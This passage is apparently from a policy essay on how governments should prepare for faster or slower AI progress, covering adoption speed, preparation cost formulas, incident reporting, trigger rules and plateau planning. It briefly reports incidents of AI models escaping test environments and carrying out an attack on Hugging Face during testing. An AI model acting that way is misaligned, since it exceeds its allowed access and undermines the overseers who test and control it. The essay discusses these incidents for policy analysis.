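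AI may not have caused all of that gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of them would have recruited fewer beginners anyway. The researchers tried to account for firm-wide shocks, but a payroll comparison can't rule out every other cause. If AI caused most of the gap, its first effects on jobs appeared within three years, long before most firms had adopted it.

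The data support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI changes firms slowly, but the decades they expect look too long for some groups. A labour ministry probably has several years before AI affects most workers, but it has little or no time left to prepare for effects on young programmers.

### Where slow adoption gives no extra time

Some harms don't depend on organisations. One person with an app can make a fake sexual image of a classmate in minutes. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after such images, made with X's Grok tool, appeared there. The Commission could act at once because it used an existing law, the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's new ban on systems that generate such material applies from 2 December 2026, about ten months after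 the investigation began. That is fast for EU legislation, but far slower than the spread of the images.

Slow adoption can make cyberattacks more dangerous. Attackers can use a new model immediately, while a hospital may need months to test and install a security update on old equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI also helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Large software companies can do this quickly, but small organisations often can't, so slow adoption leaves their computers exposed even as it protects their staff from sudden automation.

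A model can cause harm before its release. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, about three weeks before the Commission gained its power to fine developers. A European association of small digital businesses called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence", according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

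Frontier developers can use new models internally even sooner, putting them to work on their own research the day training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. California's SB 53 partly covers this internal use by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks involved. The White House accord also applies during training. A law that applies only once a model is on sale would not cover internal use before then, however quickly a legislature passed it.

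## Should societies plan as if the time were short?

A government preparing for more capable AI can act so early that its rules don't fit the technology, or so late that it can't prevent the harm. It has to decide which risk to take before it knows when the capabilities will arrive.

Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control". For example, a city could easily have restricted cars in 1900, but nobody knew then that their exhaust would cause smog. By the time the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit explained the cause of Los Angeles's smog in the 1950s, millions of people depended on driving. Collingridge doubted that better predictions would solve the problem, so he wanted societies to keep their technologies and decisions flexible enough that mistakes would be easy to correct.

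Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) reviews decades of experience and finds the dilemma less hopeless than it sounds. Societies have usually managed a new technology well when they already understood its possible harms, as with many kinds of pollution. They have also controlled poorly understood risks at small numbers of well-run sites, such as nuclear power stations, and in scientific research. In the 1970s, for example, biologists paused some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules.

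Parson puts AI among the harder cases, because the term covers many activities whose risks depend on how people use them. Frontier training is easier to monitor, since only a few companies can afford it and they need enormous data centres. Open models and everyday uses are much more scattered. A government can therefore control AI more easily while a company is developing a model than after the model is widely used.

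The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is especially hard to escape with AI because waiting may not bring the necessary knowledge. Evidence comes slowly, partly because companies keep much of what they know private and partly because tests before release often miss problems. In one experiment Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. By the time researchers find such a problem in a released model, the developer may have already replaced that model.

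### Reasons to start early

Some preparations take years no matter how much a government spends. IFP points out that people planning a biological attack mainly lack information, which AI can supply quickly, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment. If AI greatly speeds up research, many such problems could arrive together. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* warns that a century's worth of technological progress could occur in a few years, bringing hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) treats the point when AI agents become strong independent researchers as a "natural deadline" for having safeguards ready.

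Late preparation might go faster than this suggests, because governments can move quickly in emergencies and AI could help with the work, as it already does in software security. But AI can't make two governments trust each other, and factories still take time to build. Even in software security, time can be short. In August 2026 IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would have models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which would leave about four months to strengthen American computer systems.

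Preparing unnecessarily is also a less serious mistake than being unprepared. If a government trains inspectors and the danger doesn't appear, it has wasted some salaries, but if a dangerous capability arrives and nobody is ready, the damage may be permanent. Parson notes that pollution rules usually come late and then catch up, but this works only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

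But too much caution can also be deadly. Parson cites estimates that pollution from coal power killed about 13,200 Americans in 2010, while the Chernobyl nuclear accident will eventually kill about 4,000 people. A safety rule that made nuclear power unaffordable and kept coal plants running could have caused more deaths than it prevented. A rule that delayed an AI-designed medicine could do the same. The difference in consequences is therefore a much better argument for cheap, reversible precautions than for slowing AI down.

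Preparing early can be worthwhile even if early arrival is unlikely. Suppose that preparing costs *C*, being unprepared costs *L*, and the chance of early arrival is *p*. If preparation prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

If preparation costs $1 billion and prevents $20 billion of damage, it is worthwhile as long as the chance that the time is short is above 5 per cent. People who put that chance at 10 per cent and people who put it at 60 per cent should then both favour preparing. If preparation costs $10 billion, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent, so only the second group should favour it.

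This formula can mislead when *L* is enormous. If *L* stands for human extinction, even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify almost any expense. But governments face many possible disasters, and some precautions make matters worse, for example by pushing AI development into secret military projects. A measure is worth taking only if it removes more risk than it adds, and more than the same money would remove elsewhere.

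### What early action can cost

Rules such as the AI Act's threshold for training compute can become outdated before they take effect. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now get better results by using more compute when a model runs, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. The EU changed some of the Act's deadlines in about eight months, although CFG had expected the Act to be difficult to amend. However, postponing duties is probably easier than adding them.

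Rules can also protect large companies from competition. If every developer needed a $20 million audit, it would cost Anthropic about 0.02 per cent of its $81 billion run rate, but a company with $100 million in revenue would spend a fifth of that revenue. CNAS warns that the government could lose some of its power to protect national security if an AI company became too big to fail. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but one of them might still release a dangerous model.

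Adam Thierer, who opposes controlling technologies pre-emptively, makes a more general objection in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). He criticises calls to regulate technologies such as AI "early and often", a solution he thinks the dilemma of control already implies. His criticism is a good argument against demanding that developers prove a product harmless before they sell it, since nobody can prove that. It is weaker against Collingridge's own remedy of flexible decisions, because these leave people free to try a technology and learn from it.

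Warnings that don't come true can make later ones less believable. Leicht worries that people would treat a pause in AI progress as proof that past warnings were wrong, and would then distrust both the policies and the people who proposed them. Even a correct warning can look wrong for years. An event with a 10 per cent chance of happening each year has a 59 per cent chance of not happening in the next five. Forecasters can protect themselves somewhat by stating probabilities and conditions, but many people will remember only the predicted year.

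AI companies also benefit when people believe time is short. Investors may pay more for shares in a company that expects to transform the economy soon, and politicians who fear falling behind China may offer it permits, power lines or exemptions from competition law. The companies' warnings can still be true, and METR's investigation supported some of Anthropic's claims. But governments have good reason to prefer measures that would be worth having even if the companies were exaggerating. They should also consider whether a measure burdens developers, as a duty to open their records would, or benefits them, as faster permits for data centres would.

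### When it pays to wait

The simple formula assumes that a government must prepare now or never. Often it can wait a year, see how AI develops and then decide. Let *q* be the chance that the capability arrives during that year and catches the government unprepared. Otherwise, suppose the government learns for certain whether the capability is coming, and prepares only if it is. On average, waiting then costs:

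*q* × *L* + (*p* − *q*) × *C*

Preparing now costs *C*, so waiting is cheaper when:

*q* < (1 − *p*) × *C* / (*L* − *C*)

The table compares two measures that would each prevent a loss of 20. The chance of early arrival is 30 per cent, including a 10 per cent chance of arrival during the year of waiting.

| | Measure that costs 1 | Measure that costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
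| Prepare now | 1 | 5 |
| Wait a year, then prepare only if necessary | 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 | 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 |

For both measures, preparing now is better than never preparing. But the government should start the cheap measure at once and wait on the expensive one. Waiting is better for the cheap measure only if *q* is below about 4 per cent, and for the expensive one if *q* is below about 23 per cent. People who expect powerful AI around 2050 think *q* is very low, so they have a reason to wait even on some cheap measures, as long as the warning signs would be clear.

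The value of waiting depends heavily on clear warning signs. If the government would overlook the danger half the time, delaying the expensive measure would cost 4.5, almost as much as preparing now. If the government learned nothing during the year, waiting would only add risk. Forecasters have seen much new data since 2025 and still disagree by decades, so another year may not settle much unless governments pay for better tests and get access to what companies know.

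Measures that take longer to set up need an earlier start. If a measure takes two years to set up, a government that waits a year to begin will be without it during the third year. The relevant *q* is then the chance that the capability arrives in that year, which may be much higher than the chance that it arrives next year.

### Measures for short and long windows

IFP proposes 23 "low-regret" measures for governments and companies in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A low-regret measure is worth having even if the danger turns out to be small. The table shows how seven kinds of measure would do if time is short and if it isn't.

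| Measure | If the window is short | If the window is long | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement capacity | Officials notice dangers sooner | Later rules fit the technology better | Build it |
| Incident reporting | Other companies and governments get a warning | Courts, insurers and lawmakers get a record | Require it |
| Trigger-based rules | They take effect without a new law | They cost little until AI reaches the trigger | Choose triggers and rehearse the response |
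| Emergency powers | Officials can act within days | Officials have years in which to misuse them | Keep them narrow and temporary |
| Worker support | It helps people who lose jobs suddenly | It also helps in ordinary recessions | Strengthen general support |
| Licensing | It may not be ready in time | It can shield large companies and become outdated | Prepare it only for exceptional dangers |
| International ability to slow development | It may come too late, but few other measures restrain foreign rivals | The technology for it has time to mature | Fund the research |

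Measurement is the easiest step to justify. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together planned to invest more than that every hour in 2026. Even with that money, CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

Incident reporting is also inexpensive, but existing laws miss some incidents. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. Reports help only if someone reads them and acts on them. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far on how much such practices reduce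 risk.

People who expect a capability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2050 can agree on a trigger-based rule. *Artificial Canaries* recommends looking for early warning signs, so that governments can concentrate on uses of AI that are close enough to influence but have not yet had an impact. The trigger has to come well before the danger. If a response takes 12 months and time horizons double every four months, the trigger should be one-eighth of the dangerous level, or one sixty-fourth if they double every two months. Officials also need to be able to tell when AI has reached the trigger, which even Anthropic has found hard with its own threshold.

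Emergency powers are useful when events move faster than a legislature. Texas's governor did not wait for lawmakers before stopping new data centres from joining the main grid. A president with similar powers over AI could order a developer to shut down a model that had escaped its test environment, but could also use a vaguely worded power to punish a company for its politics. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by defining an emergency narrowly and making each order expire within weeks unless they vote to renew it.

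Governments can support workers without knowing which jobs AI will replace, because spending on unemployment benefits rises when people lose their jobs and falls when they find new ones. Retraining is riskier. For example, a programming course that looked sensible in 2022 would have prepared young people for a field that now employs fewer of them.

Licensing is harder to justify this early. A regulator needs staff and standards before it can judge applications, so a licensing system started in 2027 would probably miss a capability that arrived that year. CNAS expects rigid rules to work badly because AI changes so quickly. It prefers disclosure, clear liability, insurance and government purchasing, which can reward safer products without a regulator approving each one. But courts usually act only after something has gone wrong, so licences could still make sense for a few capabilities that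 might cause irreversible harm.

The ability to slow AI internationally takes longest to build. Countries would have to check each other's data centres without learning trade secrets. An electricity meter might show whether chips are training a model or serving customers, because the two use power differently. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the work and compare it with what the other country had declared. IFP says these methods are immature and that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. A single rack of advanced chips for testing can cost over $3 million, which is a lot for a university but very little for a government. Tools for enforcing a narrow, sensible agreement could also make a broad, unwise one easier to enforce.

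### Pacing AI with a trigger

In response to the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, IFP examined whether to slow AI. It found real evidence that companies are getting closer to automating AI research, but much weaker evidence on how much this would speed up AI and how dangerous that would be. IFP still couldn't rule out serious harm.

The signatories had not specified what pacing would involve. IFP proposes a trigger-based rule. Governments and experts would decide which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as safety research, defences against misuse or new products. As an illustration, IFP suggests that one threshold could be an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption.

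Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines now, though it doesn't claim that current automation justifies moving resources. One of its reasons is that frightened politicians might otherwise choose cruder measures, such as a ban on data centres.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, promoted the recommendations in *Import AI 468* (2026) as a way to give governments, especially the American one, more options. Anthropic would benefit from several of them, including faster connections to the power grid and help against Chinese companies that train their models on its models' answers. Those benefits make Clark's support weaker evidence for the plan, though they don't make the plan wrong.

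IFP doesn't settle how strong the incentives would have to be. A company that expects self-improving AI to give it a permanent lead won't stop working on it for a modest subsidy. Some of IFP's recommendations may also conflict. It wants to extend the American lead over China, now about eight months, with stricter export controls and better protection against the copying and theft of American models. It thinks these measures together might, at best, extend the lead to over two years, which would give American companies time to be careful. But the companies might use that time to race each other, and China may be less willing to discuss joint limits with a country that is trying to hold it back. New power stations and data centres would also provide more computing power for research that IFP might later want to slow.

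### Planning for a plateau

In 2024, Leicht advised governments to prepare in case AI progress stalled. He thought that politicians would become complacent during a plateau and that companies would press them to remove safety rules in order to revive growth. Meanwhile, computing power would keep getting cheaper and people would keep adopting existing AI.

Progress could then be very fast when investment returned. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year, the same budget buys 2.7 times as much after a three-year slump. Businesses used to AI would also adopt new models quickly, leaving less time to find the models' faults. Leicht adds that a new kind of AI might bring dangers that safeguards designed for today's models don't address.

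AI has not stalled since Leicht wrote, and Anthropic has earned far more than sceptics of the industry's profits might have expected. But his advice doesn't depend on when a plateau comes. He recommends cautious predictions and regulators equipped to follow the technology however it develops. IFP recommends something similar for a government facing very rapid progress, so better regulators are a sensible investment whether progress is rapid or levels off.

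A slump in investment would probably give societies more time but make them less willing to use it. A slump lasting several years could delay capabilities expected around 2030 by a year or more. Governments could use that time well, since engineers laid off by AI companies would be easier to hire. But a recession would reduce tax revenue, and ministers trying to save jobs might loosen the rules for an industry whose investment had been supporting the economy.

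The fall in share prices in autumn 2026 hasn't made politicians complacent so far. During the same weeks, American voters supported limits on data centres almost everywhere and gave Congress to the party more inclined to regulate AI. But new models were still appearing, so people had little reason to think the danger had passed. A slump in which models stopped improving for a year or two would be more likely to do so. Legislatures could protect their preparations by funding testing bodies for several years at a time and writing triggers into law while the public is still paying attention.
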